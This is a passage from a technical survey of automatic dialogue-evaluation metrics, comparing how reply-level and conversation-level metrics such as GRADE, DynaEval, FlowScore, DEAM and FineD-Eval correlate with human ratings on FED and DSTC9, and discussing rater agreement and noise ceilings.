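FED, short for fine-grained evaluation of dialog, is named after a metric that Mehri and Eskenazi (2020) introduced in the same paper, *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT*. They used 124 conversations released by a team at Google. In 40 of them a person talks to Google's chatbot Meena, in 44 to an older chatbot, Mitsuku, and in 40 to another person who plays the system's part. The conversations average about 14 utterances.

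Five crowd workers judged each conversation without knowing which system had taken part. They first rated three of the system's replies, then answered 11 questions about the whole conversation. Ten covered particular qualities, such as whether the system was consistent, discussed topics in depth or recovered from its errors. For the last, the workers rated their overall impression from 1 to 5.

DSTC9 is the ninth Dialog System Technology Challenge, one of a series of research contests. For its interactive track, Mehri, Feng and colleagues recruited users through Facebook advertisements (*Interactive Evaluation of Dialog Track at DSTC9*, 2022). The users weren't paid, so they could talk about anything and leave when they lost interest. Three crowd workers later read each conversation and answered the same 11 questions.

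The rated set contains 2,200 conversations, 200 from each of 11 systems. The conversations average 27 utterances, whereas each reply in the GRADE project's data has only two utterances of context.

### Good reply metrics, poor conversation metrics

The next table compares the four best reply metrics with DynaEval, FlowScore and the FED metric. DynaEval is designed to score whole conversations. FlowScore measures how closely a system's utterances follow the course that a model trained on human discussions would predict. The FED metric estimates how likely the language model DialoGPT is to respond with comments such as "That is really interesting!" All figures are Pearson correlations, and asterisks again mark values that are not significant.

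| Metric | FED conversations | DSTC9 conversations | DSTC9 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRADE | −0.034* | −0.078 | −0.674 |
| USL-H | 0.073* | 0.105 | 0.566* |
| USR | 0.093* | 0.019* | 0.149* |
| DEB | −0.130* | 0.085 | 0.683 |
| DynaEval | 0.503 | 0.093 | 0.652 |
| FlowScore | −0.073* | 0.147 | 0.907 |
| FED metric | 0.222 | 0.128 | 0.559* |

On FED, none of the four reply metrics correlates significantly with the ratings. FED has only 124 conversations, so the margin of error is nearly 0.18 in either direction, and a weak correlation is still possible. On DSTC9, where the margin is about 0.04, GRADE's scores have a reliably negative correlation with the ratings but account for only 0.6 percent of their variance.

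DynaEval shows the reverse pattern, averaging only 0.14 on the nine sets of single replies but reaching 0.503 on FED conversations. It falls to 0.093 on DSTC9 conversations, where even the best metric, FlowScore, accounts for only about 2 percent of the variance.

Noisy ratings are part of the problem on DSTC9. *FineD-Eval* (2022) notes that raters agreed much less about the DSTC9 conversations than about FED's.

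The method of scoring conversations may also have put reply metrics at a disadvantage. Yeh and colleagues don't state how they turned reply scores into conversation scores, but they list DSTC9 contexts as averaging 231.7 words and responses as averaging 10.6. This suggests that a metric such as GRADE scored only the last utterance, with the rest of the conversation as its context. Such a score would be a poor measure of the quality of the 26 earlier utterances.

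A fairer method would score every reply and combine the results. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *DynaEval*, did this for USR on the FED conversations and reported the best of several ways of combining the scores. USR's Spearman correlation with the overall ratings was 0.288, well above the 0.062 reported by Yeh and colleagues but still well below the 0.482 that Zhang and colleagues reported for DynaEval.

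### Why reply quality doesn't add up to conversation quality

Even a perfect reply metric might do poorly on whole conversations. The average overall ratings that Mehri and Eskenazi collected for FED show why:

| What people rated | Mitsuku | Meena | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single replies | 3.81 | 4.19 | 3.85 |
| Whole conversations | 3.10 | 4.11 | 4.60 |

People judging single replies rated Meena highest and put the human speakers level with Mitsuku. When the same people judged whole conversations, they rated the human speakers highest and Mitsuku far behind. A metric that reproduced the reply ratings exactly would therefore rank Meena above the human speakers, however it averaged those ratings.

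Some faults, such as repetition or never staying on a subject for long, are visible only across several utterances. In FED, human speakers outscored Meena by the most on depth of topic (2.78 to 2.28 on a three-point scale) and diversity (2.88 to 2.46).

### Ranking systems well and conversations badly

On DSTC9, FlowScore correlates at 0.907 with the ratings of systems but at only 0.147 with the ratings of conversations. This gap is possible because the systems' average ratings are close together, while conversations with any one system can vary widely.

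The averages that Mehri and colleagues report range from 3.60 to 4.15, with a standard deviation of 0.17. Suppose that the ratings of each system's conversations have a standard deviation of 0.8 around that system's average. This figure is invented but plausible for a five-point scale. The share of the total variance that comes from differences between systems is then

0.17² / (0.17² + 0.8²) = 0.04

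A metric that identified only which system was talking, and gave every conversation that system's average human rating, would have a correlation of 1 with human ratings at system level. At dialogue level, its correlation would be the square root of 0.04, or about 0.2.

Averaging a system's scores over 200 conversations cuts the chance variation to about a fourteenth of that for a single conversation. If a metric tends to score better systems' conversations even slightly higher, the systems' average scores can therefore end up in nearly the right order. Averaging can also strengthen a negative correlation, as it does for GRADE, whose correlation goes from −0.078 for single conversations to −0.674 for systems.

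The same calculation helps explain DynaEval's much better result on FED. The average ratings of Mitsuku, Meena and the human speakers have a standard deviation of about 0.63, nearly four times that of the DSTC9 systems. With the same invented spread of 0.8 within each group, a metric that recognized only the type of speaker would reach a correlation of about 0.6 on FED. A metric can therefore do well on FED by distinguishing people from a weak chatbot, even if it can't tell a good conversation with Meena from a bad one. Zhang and colleagues don't report the correlations within each group that would show whether DynaEval can do both.

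### Eleven systems

The system-level figures for DSTC9 are based on very few data points. Yeh and colleagues report 20 systems, but Mehri and colleagues list 11, including two of their own baselines. The significance marks in the comparison also fit 11, because the FED metric's correlation of 0.559 would have been significant with 20 systems.

With 11 systems, the 95 percent confidence interval for DynaEval's correlation of 0.652 runs from about 0.09 to 0.90. FlowScore's interval is narrower, from 0.67 to 0.98. Its result also doesn't depend on a few very weak systems. Without the two lowest-rated systems, the scores published in *Conversations Are Not Flat* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) still give a correlation of 0.86.

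The FED metric is a better example of how much one system can affect the correlation. Mehri and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of 0.49 between its scores and the human ranking. Most of the disagreement comes from a single system, which people ranked tenth and the metric ranked second. Without that system, the correlation rises to 0.75.

A metric's results on a few systems may not carry over to a larger and stronger group. USR had a system-level Spearman correlation of 0.900 on the USR project's TopicalChat replies, which came from a handful of systems. Mehri and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.35 on DSTC9's single-reply track, which also used TopicalChat contexts but had 33 entries. All the entries used pre-trained models, and their average ratings lay between 3.88 and 4.28, so there was much less difference to detect.

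*How to Choose How to Choose Your Chatbot* (2023) examines this problem on a larger scale, with 1,750 systems trained for the purpose. Correlations were lower among the top systems than among all of them. Comparing only the top systems is a harder but more useful test, because developers usually need to choose between good systems.

Mehri and colleagues found that a very simple measure, the average number of turns per conversation, also did well on DSTC9. It ranked the systems with a Spearman correlation of 0.94, slightly above FlowScore's 0.90. Users averaged about 13 turns with each of the two best systems and about six with the worst. This measure works only when people are free to leave, as DSTC9's unpaid users were, but it shows that a metric can achieve a high correlation across 11 systems without analyzing what they said.

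### Metrics do best on their own data

A metric often does unusually well on the data used in the paper that introduced it. Yeh and colleagues suggest that the metric's training data may come from the same domain, its design may suit the questions raters were asked, or its creators may have tuned it to that data.

GRADE has a modest advantage on its own three sets of replies, where its correlation is 0.08 higher than the average for DEB, USR and USL-H. Its correlation is level with that average on the four sets that none of these metrics came with, and 0.08 lower on USR's two sets.

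Three sets of replies to DailyDialog contexts provide a good test of the training-domain explanation:

| Metric | GRADE's set | PredictiveEngage's set | HolisticEval's set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRADE | 0.278 | 0.600 | 0.678 |
| PredictiveEngage | −0.133 | 0.429 | −0.033* |
| HolisticEval | 0.025* | 0.368 | 0.670 |
| DEB | 0.337 | 0.516 | 0.584 |

A match between the training and test domains isn't enough for a metric to work well, because some metrics do much better on one of the three test sets than on another. PredictiveEngage works only on its own set, and HolisticEval does far better on its own set than on GRADE's. GRADE's correlation is lowest on its own set, but DEB's is lowest there too, so those replies are probably harder to rank.

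The training domain doesn't explain the results on whole conversations either. DynaEval was trained on conversations between people from other datasets, not on the chats with Meena and Mitsuku in FED. FlowScore's underlying model was trained on Reddit comments, while the DSTC9 conversations were between chatbots and Facebook users.

The match between what a metric was designed to measure and what raters were asked to judge explains more. PredictiveEngage estimates how engaging a reply is, and its dataset contains ratings of engagement. GRADE was built to measure coherence, and its creators asked raters about coherence. ConvAI2 and PersonaChat contain very similar chats, yet GRADE's correlation with human ratings is 0.566 on its own ConvAI2 replies and 0.358 on USR's PersonaChat replies. The two datasets also used different systems and raters, however, so the question raters were asked may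 not be the only cause of the gap.

Tuning is harder to test. GRADE's creators tuned its number of ConceptNet neighbors on their own DailyDialog ratings, but the choice made little difference. When Li and colleagues introduced FlowScore, they reported correlations of 0.91 and 0.90 on the 11 DSTC9 systems but no test on another set of rated conversations. Yeh and colleagues' figure of 0.907 comes from the same conversations and ratings, so it confirms the calculation but is not independent evidence that the metric works.

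Li and colleagues also scored 200 conversations between people, and FlowScore rated them better than those of any chatbot. But these conversations came from a different collection, so the metric may have responded to other differences between the texts. FED is a fairer test because its human speakers and chatbots come from the same project. People rated the human speakers in FED much higher, but FlowScore's correlation with human ratings on that dataset was −0.073.

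*Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (2022) suggests, based on the comparison, that researchers may often unintentionally over-optimize for their target data. Selective publication could have a similar effect, since a team is more likely to publish a metric that does well on its data. Researchers would need new ratings of the same kind, gathered after the metric was finished, to tell whether it did well because of tuning or because its design suited the data.

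### Longer contexts

Yeh and colleagues also looked at how metrics perform at different dialogue lengths. FED's rated replies are useful here because they come from the middle of real conversations. *Automatic Evaluation and Moderation of Open-domain Dialogue Systems* (2021) reports an average length of 10.4 utterances for FED's dialogues, counting the reply, compared with 3.0 for GRADE's DailyDialog set.

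All four of the best reply metrics do worse on FED's replies than on the GRADE project's three sets:

| Metric | Average on GRADE's three sets | FED replies |
|---|---|---|
| GRADE | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| DEB | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| USL-H | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| USR | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| DynaEval | 0.13 | 0.32 |

DynaEval improves, as one would expect from a metric that uses the structure of a longer conversation. The systems and raters also differ, so the table can't show how much of the change is due to length.

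GRADE handles long contexts poorly because it averages over all the keywords in its graph. The reply supplies about a third of the keywords when the context has two utterances, but would supply only a tenth if it had nine. The graph would then mostly describe the context.

Conversation length might explain why GRADE ranks the DSTC9 systems backward. People talked longer with the better systems, so if GRADE gives lower scores as the context grows, it would penalize the systems they preferred. Comparing GRADE's scores on conversations of equal length would test this.

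### Combining metrics

Because the metrics have different strengths, Yeh and colleagues also explored combining them. If two metrics are put on the same scale and averaged, the combined correlation with human ratings is

r = (r₁ + r₂) / √(2 + 2s)

where r₁ and r₂ are the two metrics' own correlations with the ratings and s is their correlation with each other. Suppose both metrics correlate with people at 0.3. If s is 0.9, averaging them gives 0.31, which is hardly worth the trouble. If s is 0.2, it gives 0.39. Combining metrics therefore helps most when they make different mistakes.

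DynaEval and the FED metric may be such a pair. On the FED conversations, Zhang and colleagues found that DynaEval correlated better with ratings of coherence (Spearman 0.423 against 0.251), while the FED metric correlated better with ratings of topic depth (0.522 against 0.439).

On DSTC9, however, combining metrics would help little, because each one correlates only weakly with the conversation ratings. The three highest correlations are 0.147 for FlowScore, 0.128 for the FED metric and 0.114 for PredictiveEngage. Even if these three metrics were uncorrelated with one another, their average would have a correlation of only about 0.22 with the ratings, which is 5 percent of the variance.

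## How people rate whole conversations, and how far they agree

The correlations in the 2021 comparison depend on the human ratings as much as on the metrics. A person's rating of a conversation varies with the question they are asked and with whether they took part or only read it. Two people often disagree about the same conversation. If the ratings are noisy enough, even a perfect metric will correlate weakly with them.

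### Four ways of asking

Researchers use four main procedures to have people judge a chatbot over several turns:

| Procedure | Example question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rate each turn | "Is the response relevant to the conversation?" | No, somewhat or yes |
| Rate the finished conversation | "How much did you enjoy talking to this user?" | 1 to 4 |
| Compare two conversations | "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" | Speaker 1 or speaker 2 |
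| Mark specific behaviors | Does this reply contradict something the chatbot said earlier? | Yes or no, for every reply |

The first question comes from Mehri and Eskenazi's FED questionnaire, and the second from the ConvAI2 chatbot contest.

Rating every turn is slow, and the ratings may not reflect what the person thinks of the whole conversation. Rating the finished conversation is quicker, but some people are stricter than others, and the first chatbot a person sees influences how they rate the next. Asking people to compare two chatbots largely avoids differences in strictness, since a strict and a lenient rater can still prefer the same one, but it doesn't show whether either chatbot is good. Behavior labels show what went wrong, but not how much each fault matters.

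### ACUTE-Eval: comparing two conversations

The best-known comparison procedure is *ACUTE-EVAL* (Li, Weston and Roller, 2019). A rater sees two complete conversations side by side, each between a chatbot and a person, and chooses between the two chatbots. The chatbots' lines are in color and the people's are in gray.

Li and colleagues tried 13 wordings of the question on easy pairs, in which a human speaker was plainly better than a weak, repetitive chatbot. When they asked which speaker was interesting and which was boring, 86.7 percent of raters gave the same answer, compared with 69.6 percent when they asked which was "more boring to talk to". They collected only about 20 answers per wording, so a gap this large could easily be due to chance.

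Comparisons can detect differences that ratings miss. Four chatbots that discuss Wikipedia topics and the human speakers form ten pairs. Comparisons showed a significant difference in engagingness for eight of these pairs, while ratings of finished conversations did so for six.

### ABC-Eval: marking what went wrong

In *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, Finch, Finch and Choi (2022) tried all four procedures on the same conversations. They had 46 students hold 400 conversations, averaging about 30 messages each, with four chatbots. Experienced paid annotators then judged them.

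The team's own procedure, ABC-Eval, has 16 yes-or-no labels for behaviors such as contradicting oneself, ignoring the user or getting a fact wrong. In an example from *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis* (2023), the first of three replies contains an incorrect fact and the third contradicts an earlier statement. The labels are therefore 1, 0 and 0 for incorrect facts, and 0, 0 and 1 for self-contradiction. The conversation's score for a behavior is the share of replies that show it, which here is one third for each.

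Finch and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. In their first pilot, annotators watched for up to nine behaviors at once, and alpha was only 0.18. They then split the work into tasks with at most four labels, and alpha rose to 0.49. Part of the gain came from using more graduate-level annotators, but alpha also rose among those annotators alone, from 0.39 to 0.50.

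In the main study, a second annotator judged 100 of the conversations. Annotators agreed more on most behavior labels than on most ratings and comparisons. For each procedure, the next table gives the median working time, the estimated cost of judging all 400 conversations at $20 an hour, and how many of the six pairs of chatbots could be told apart on consistency.

| Procedure | Time | Cost | Pairs told apart |
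|---|---|---|---|
| Rate each turn | 19.9 minutes | $2,658 | 2 |
| Rate the finished conversation | 2.8 minutes | $374 | 2 |
| Compare two conversations | 4.4 minutes per pair | $290 | 1 |
| Mark behaviors (final set of labels) | 15.2 minutes | $2,023 | 5 |

The 5 is for self-contradiction. The label for contradicting the user distinguished only one pair, so behavior labels aren't always more sensitive. Finch and colleagues chose the final set of labels after seeing these results, which favors their procedure. They still suggest that rating the finished conversation may be the most cost-effective and robust way to measure overall quality, and recommend adding behavior labels to find specific weaknesses.

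The labels also help explain why reply quality and conversation quality differ. Contradictions and needless repetition appeared in about 5 percent of replies. If such errors occur independently, a conversation with 15 chatbot replies has a 54 percent chance of containing at least one.

### Five procedures on the same chatbots

Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, compared rating procedures on four versions of Facebook's chatbot BlenderBot. Crowd workers held conversations in which each side spoke six times. The table shows how often workers said they would rather talk at length to the main version than to each of the others.

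| Procedure | Against a version with shorter replies | Against a smaller network | Against a version without dialogue fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two replies at every turn | 74% | 49% | 93% |
| Compare two conversations with people | 77% | 56% | 70% |
| Compare two conversations of a chatbot with itself | 82% | 55% | 66% |
| Judge each reply of one chatbot | 55% | 59% | 64% |
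| Rate the finished conversation | 58% | 60% | 71% |

No procedure was best for all three comparisons. Smith and colleagues suggest that differences in length are obvious when two chatbots appear side by side. Replies that make little sense may be most obvious to someone in the middle of a conversation, which would explain the 93 percent.

That figure also depends partly on how the team counted. They left out the first turn and scored each conversation as a win for whichever version won more turns. When every choice counts equally, the first row becomes 63, 48 and 80 percent. The team also treats a higher win rate as a sign of a more sensitive procedure, which assumes that the main version is better.

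Collecting data for the comparison procedures took about six hours of work for each pair of chatbots and each question. The two procedures that judge one chatbot at a time took 4.4 hours per chatbot. Scores from these two procedures depended heavily on the day, so the team had to test all four chatbots at the same time.

Replies late in a conversation also influenced the final rating more than early ones did. A metric that takes a simple average of its scores for the replies would not reflect this.

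### Talking to a chatbot and reading someone else's conversation

The ratings in both FED and DSTC9 came from readers. They had to guess from the text what the person talking to the chatbot wanted and whether that person felt understood, which the person would have known directly.

Svikhnushina and Pu (2024), in *Online vs Offline*, measured the difference using an existing collection of conversations between people and four chatbots. The people had acted out emotional situations and then rated the chatbot. Svikhnushina and Pu had new raters judge the same conversations, with three ratings for each task.

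The readers hardly agreed with one another, with alphas from 0.05 for politeness to 0.11 for the overall rating. Their ratings correlated at only 0.32 with those of the participants who had the conversations. The participants' ratings showed that the chatbots' performance depended on whether the situation was happy or unhappy, but the readers' ratings did not.

GPT-4's ratings of the same text had a Spearman correlation of 0.58 with the participants' ratings, so the text of the conversations isn't the main obstacle. Human readers evidently missed information in the text or rated the conversations too inconsistently.

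### Self-play as a cheaper substitute

Conversations with people are expensive to collect, so some researchers let a chatbot talk to itself. Ghandeharioun, Shen and colleagues used these conversations to predict the ratings that people gave chatbots after talking to them (*Approximating Interactive Human Evaluation with Self-Play for Open-Domain Dialog Systems*, 2019).

They gathered 565 such ratings for 12 chatbots, then had each chatbot hold 100 conversations with itself, each ten turns long. A program measured features such as positive emotion, similarity between successive utterances and the use of questions. It combined them as

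score = constant + Σ (weight × feature)

The program set each chatbot's weights using only people's conversations with the other chatbots. The chatbots' average scores had a Pearson correlation above 0.7 with their average quality ratings, while the correlations for existing metrics were below 0.5. This result is promising but uncertain, because with 12 chatbots the 95 percent confidence interval for a correlation of 0.7 runs from about 0.2 to 0.9.

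Li and colleagues also used ACUTE-Eval to have people judge the self-play conversations, and six of the seven chatbots kept the same order as in conversations with people. The exception, a chatbot from the company Hugging Face, fell from fourth place to last because its conversations with itself quickly became nonsensical. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020), the BlenderBot paper, therefore took a sensible approach by using self-play for some design choices and conversations with people for the final evaluation.

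Self-play also can't show how well a chatbot talks with a different partner. *Bipartite-play Dialogue Collection for Practical Automatic Evaluation of Dialogue Systems* (Sato, Kishinami and colleagues, 2022) describes a chatbot that conversed well with a strong partner but contradicted itself with a weak one. When the weak partner kept asking where the chatbot was located, it said its company was in the Midwest and later said Los Angeles.

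The team scored 11 chatbots with a version of the FED metric. The Spearman correlation with the human ranking was 0.77 when each chatbot talked to itself and 0.85 when the chatbots talked to a fixed set of 24 partners. With so few chatbots, the difference could be due to chance, but using fixed partners also makes results comparable between studies.

### Agreement about newer systems

Raters still often disagree, even though chatbots have improved. For *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in language models, three people judged the same conversations. When they had to pick a winner, pairs of raters agreed 57.6 percent of the time on average, compared with roughly 50 percent by chance. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labeled each turn, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the turns.

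*MEDAL* (2025) reports much higher agreement for chatbot conversations in several languages. Annotators marked whether a conversation contained problems such as repetition or unsafe content, and agreed in over 89 percent of cases. But raw percentages are misleading when a problem is rare. If two people each marked 5 percent of conversations as unsafe at random, they would still agree on about 90 percent.

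The most useful figures for judging metrics come from *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues, 2026), in which crowd workers read 200 conversations about movies and rated the recommender on 18 qualities. The recommender was a person, so the results may not carry over fully to AI systems.

The team estimated reliability, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between conversations. For satisfaction, reliability was 0.30 for one reader's rating and 0.69 for the average of about five readers' ratings. For how human the speaker seemed, it was only 0.12 and 0.41. Ratings of many of the other qualities rose and fell together, which suggests that readers formed one general impression and used it to answer several questions.

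### How noise limits the correlation

Reliability determines how well any metric can do. If the noise in the ratings is unrelated to the metric's scores, then

observed correlation = correlation with noise-free ratings × √reliability

A perfect metric has a correlation of 1 with noise-free ratings, so its correlation with the observed ratings is the square root of their reliability. If the reliability is 0.5, that correlation is about 0.71.

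Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, derives this limit and estimates it from the spread of the ratings for each item. The square of the limit should equal the correlation between two independent rounds of ratings. Cumlin tested this by splitting the raters of a set of speech recordings into two groups. The correlation estimated from one group's ratings was 0.80, the same as the actual correlation between the groups.

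More raters raise the limit. If one rater has reliability r, the average of k raters has reliability

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

In Müller and colleagues' study, the highest possible correlation for satisfaction is 0.55 with one reader and 0.83 with five. For humanness, it is 0.35 with one reader and 0.64 with five.

The same formulas help interpret the correlation of 0.32 between readers and participants. If one reader's reliability was 0.11, like the alpha for the overall rating, the average of three readers would have a reliability of 0.27 and a limit of 0.52. Dividing 0.32 by 0.52 gives 0.62, so readers and participants may have had fairly similar opinions, with noise in the ratings lowering the measured correlation.

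This limit is different from the performance of a typical human rater, whose own ratings are noisy too. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) illustrates the gap with ratings of spoken fluency. The average of 80 raters was so reliable that a perfect metric could reach 0.99. A single trained rater reached only 0.62, so a metric could beat that rater and still be far from perfect.

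### Can noise explain correlations near zero?

Low agreement between raters could explain much of the weak correlation between metrics and ratings on DSTC9. Svikhnushina and Pu calculated alphas of around 0 for all the qualities rated in that data set. If one rater's reliability were 0.02, the average of three raters would have a reliability of about 0.06, and a perfect metric would have a correlation of only 0.24 with that average. FlowScore's correlation of 0.147 with the conversation ratings would be respectable by that standard.

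However, noise of this kind brings all correlations closer to zero. It doesn't turn a positive correlation negative, so it can't explain GRADE's slight but reliable tendency to give higher scores to the conversations that people rated lower.

Noise in the human ratings is a poor explanation for metrics' weak results on FED. Mehri and Eskenazi report a correlation of 0.83 between individual overall ratings and the average for the same conversation. This overstates the agreement, because their rule for removing outliers discards one of the five ratings whenever the raters aren't unanimous. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the average includes the rating being compared. If it does, even random ratings would show a correlation of about 0.5.

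DynaEval's results are better evidence, because its correlation of 0.503 with the FED ratings would be very unlikely if the limit were much lower. Even if the limit were 0.5, USR, a reply metric with an observed correlation of 0.09, would have a correlation of only 0.18 with noise-free ratings.

*Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* suggests that correlations may also be low because a metric measures something different from what the raters judge. This fits the reply metrics' results on FED, since the raters were judging whole conversations.

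## Metrics trained or built for whole conversations, 2021 to 2026

If people rate whole conversations, it makes sense to train metrics on whole conversations too. Since 2021, several teams have done so using graphs and automatically damaged text, which earlier teams had used for sentences and replies.

### DynaEval: a graph of utterances

DynaEval, which did best on the FED conversations in the 2021 comparison, treats each utterance as a node in a graph. Its graph contains only material from the conversation, unlike GRADE's.

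DynaEval first uses RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT, to turn each utterance into a vector, and a recurrent network adds information about their order. It then connects each utterance to every other in a short conversation, but only to nearby ones in a long conversation, because the topic may have changed since the earlier utterances.

DynaEval uses nine types of connection. Eight depend on who spoke each of the two utterances and which came first (2 × 2 × 2), and the ninth links an utterance to itself. Each type has its own table of weights, so the network can treat a speaker's earlier words differently from the other person's. Each node collects information from its neighbors in two rounds. DynaEval then averages all the utterance vectors and converts the average into one score.

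Zhang and colleagues trained the metric on real conversations between people, each paired with an altered copy. They altered conversations in two ways, shown here on an invented example:

| Speaker | Original | One utterance replaced | B's utterances shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | How was the concert? | How was the concert? | How was the concert? |
| B | Loud, but the band was great. | Loud, but the band was great. | Only two songs. |
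| A | Did they play the new album? | Did they play the new album? | Did they play the new album? |
| B | Only two songs. | I take my coffee black. | Loud, but the band was great. |

The replacement comes from another conversation chosen at random. Shuffling keeps one speaker's utterances in place, because a network can detect a complete shuffle too easily. The loss has the same form as RUBER's and GRADE's, but with a margin of 1.

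Zhang and colleagues trained a separate version of DynaEval on each of the two kinds of damage and tested it on new conversations damaged in the same way. It scored the real conversation higher than the altered one in 85 to 99 percent of pairs, depending on the data set. Replaced utterances were harder to detect in longer conversations, with accuracy falling from 94 percent for conversations averaging 4 utterances to 92 percent for 8 and 85 percent for 15. Length may explain the drop, because one bad utterance has less effect on an average over many, but the three data sets also differ in other ways.

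As with reply metrics, high accuracy on such a test doesn't guarantee agreement with people. Real chatbots seldom insert a line from an unrelated conversation, as the test does. An older model, S-DiCoh, recognized 84 percent of the DailyDialog conversations with a replaced utterance, but its correlation with people's overall ratings on FED was −0.07, compared with 0.48 for DynaEval.

### DEAM: editing the meaning of a sentence

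*DEAM* (Ghazarian, Wen and colleagues, 2022) corrupts conversations in ways meant to look more like a chatbot's own mistakes. It edits the meaning of a conversation, then uses a language model to put the result into words.

The method relies on abstract meaning representation (AMR), which expresses the meaning of a sentence as a graph. The nodes are concepts, and the edges show the role each concept plays. The graph for "Have you watched Sesame Street?" has a node for watching, linked to "you" as the watcher and to the program as the thing watched. A marker shows that the sentence is a question.

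One language model converts the conversation into these graphs, a program edits them, and a second language model turns them back into text. If the program changes "watch" to "listen", the second model adds the missing "to" by itself. The team used four kinds of edit, which it illustrates with a conversation about Sesame Street:

| Damage | Original | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance | "Have you watched Sesame Street?" | "You listen to Sesame Street?" |
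| Wrong reference | "He was one of my favorite character as well" | "They are among my favorite characters as well." |
| Less engagement | "why is he green though?" | (question removed) |
| Contradiction | "I liked Oscar the Grouch." | The same speaker later adds "I hate Oscar the Grouch" |

The program creates a contradiction by copying part of the graph to another place in the conversation and negating the copy or substituting an opposite from ConceptNet. Unlike GRADE, DEAM needs this knowledge graph only to produce training data.

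DEAM is a large RoBERTa network trained to distinguish the original conversations from the damaged ones. Its score is the probability it gives to "coherent". The best evidence for the method comes from a comparison in which Ghazarian and colleagues used the same network and original conversations but changed how they damaged the conversations. The table shows Spearman correlations between the scores and people's overall ratings.

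| Damage used in training | FED | DSTC9 |
|---|---|---|
| DynaEval's replacing and shuffling | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| DEAM's four edits | 0.55 | 0.20 |

The gain on FED is large, even for a set of only 125 conversations, but the gain on DSTC9 is small. Leaving out any one of the four edits lowered the correlation on FED to between 0.35 and 0.46. Networks trained on older kinds of damage recognized DEAM's damaged conversations no better than chance, while DEAM recognized theirs more often.

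That last result may arise because a network can learn to recognize traces of the process used to damage the conversations, instead of the intended errors. The damaged conversations all passed through two language models, which introduced other changes, while the originals did not. For example, "He was really hated in 2012" came back as "He really hated in 2012", and a question about liking LeBron James lost its verb. Passing the originals through the same two models without editing them would have removed this difference, but the paper reports no such test. The traces can't fully explain the results on FED, whose conversations never passed through the two models, though they might have led DEAM to penalize the clumsy wording of a weak chatbot.

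Ghazarian and colleagues also ran a comparison in which each metric kept its own kind of network. A retrained DynaEval had a correlation of −0.40 on FED, compared with 0.48 in its original paper. They suggest that DynaEval needs more altered copies of each conversation than they gave it. The result is weak evidence about DynaEval's design, but it shows how sensitive these metrics can be to the details of training.

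### FineD-Eval: sorting real conversations

A conversation can be perfectly coherent and still be dull or unpleasant. *FineD-Eval* therefore combines three networks, one each for coherence, likability and topic depth. Some of the training data again comes from shuffling utterances. For the rest, the team took real conversations between people and sorted them into good and bad examples with existing models:

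- **Coherence:** a question-answering model checks how well the answers fit the questions.
- **Likability:** one model looks for contradictions between neighboring utterances, and another counts utterances with positive emotions.
- **Topic depth:** a model checks whether the utterances imply one another. If they do, the speakers are adding little that is new.

The labels are crude. One of the "dislikable" conversations is a polite request for a day off to see the dentist, which contains no positive emotion. Still, the trained networks' scores matched human ratings more closely than those of the models that had sorted their data. On FED, the trained likability network's scores had a correlation of 0.52 with likability ratings, compared with 0.38 for the contradiction model's.

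In one FED conversation, a chatbot says it requires "only kebabs" and answers further questions with remarks like "That's just the way it is." On a scale from 0 to 1, people rated the conversation 0.8 for coherence, 0.3 for likability, 0.2 for topic depth and 0.4 overall. DEAM, which measures only coherence, gave it 0.99. FineD-Eval scored the same three qualities at 0.61, 0.19 and 0.06, for an average of 0.29.

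### Strong results on FED, weak results elsewhere

The FineD-Eval team compared its metric with others on three sets of rated conversations: FED, DSTC9 and Persona-Eval. Persona-Eval has 3,316 conversations, each rated only by the person who took part. For reply metrics, the team averaged the scores of all the chatbot's replies in a conversation. The table shows each metric's Spearman correlation with overall ratings on FED and DSTC9, and with enjoyment ratings on Persona-Eval.

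| Metric | FED | DSTC9 | Persona-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best reply metric, averaged over replies | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| DEAM | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| FineD-Eval, coherence network only | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| FineD-Eval, all three networks | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.20 |

On FED, training on whole conversations seems to help a great deal. On the other two sets, DEAM does no better than an average of reply scores, and FineD-Eval does only slightly better. Adding the likability and topic-depth networks helps on FED but makes almost no difference elsewhere.

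FED is also the easiest of the three sets to do well on, since a metric can succeed there just by distinguishing people from a weak chatbot. FineD-Eval has a further advantage on FED, because its three qualities were chosen for how closely their ratings in FED followed the overall rating.

Noise in the ratings may explain much of the weakness on DSTC9. *FineD-Eval* reports agreement of 0.56 to 0.59 between its raters, but three people rating at random would reach 1/√3, or 0.58, if each rating was compared with an average that included it. In that case, the ratings are mostly noise, as Svikhnushina and Pu's alphas suggest, and FineD-Eval's 0.23 may be close to the maximum possible with such noisy ratings.

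FineD-Eval also cites the length of the DSTC9 conversations as a cause, since BERT-based metrics may have to truncate them. This explanation is less convincing because the conversations average about 240 words and RoBERTa normally accepts 512 tokens, so most should fit.

A 2021 contest showed how badly a metric can fail on data its designers haven't seen. *Automatic Evaluation and Moderation of Open-domain Dialogue Systems* describes the contest, which was the metric track of DSTC10. Nine teams could tune their metrics on 14 public data sets but could not train directly on the human scores. The organizers then tested the metrics on five hidden sets. The team with the best average correlation on the public sets scored 0.52 there but 0.02 on the hidden ones. The winner reached 0.30 on the hidden sets, compared with 0.18 for the organizers' baseline.

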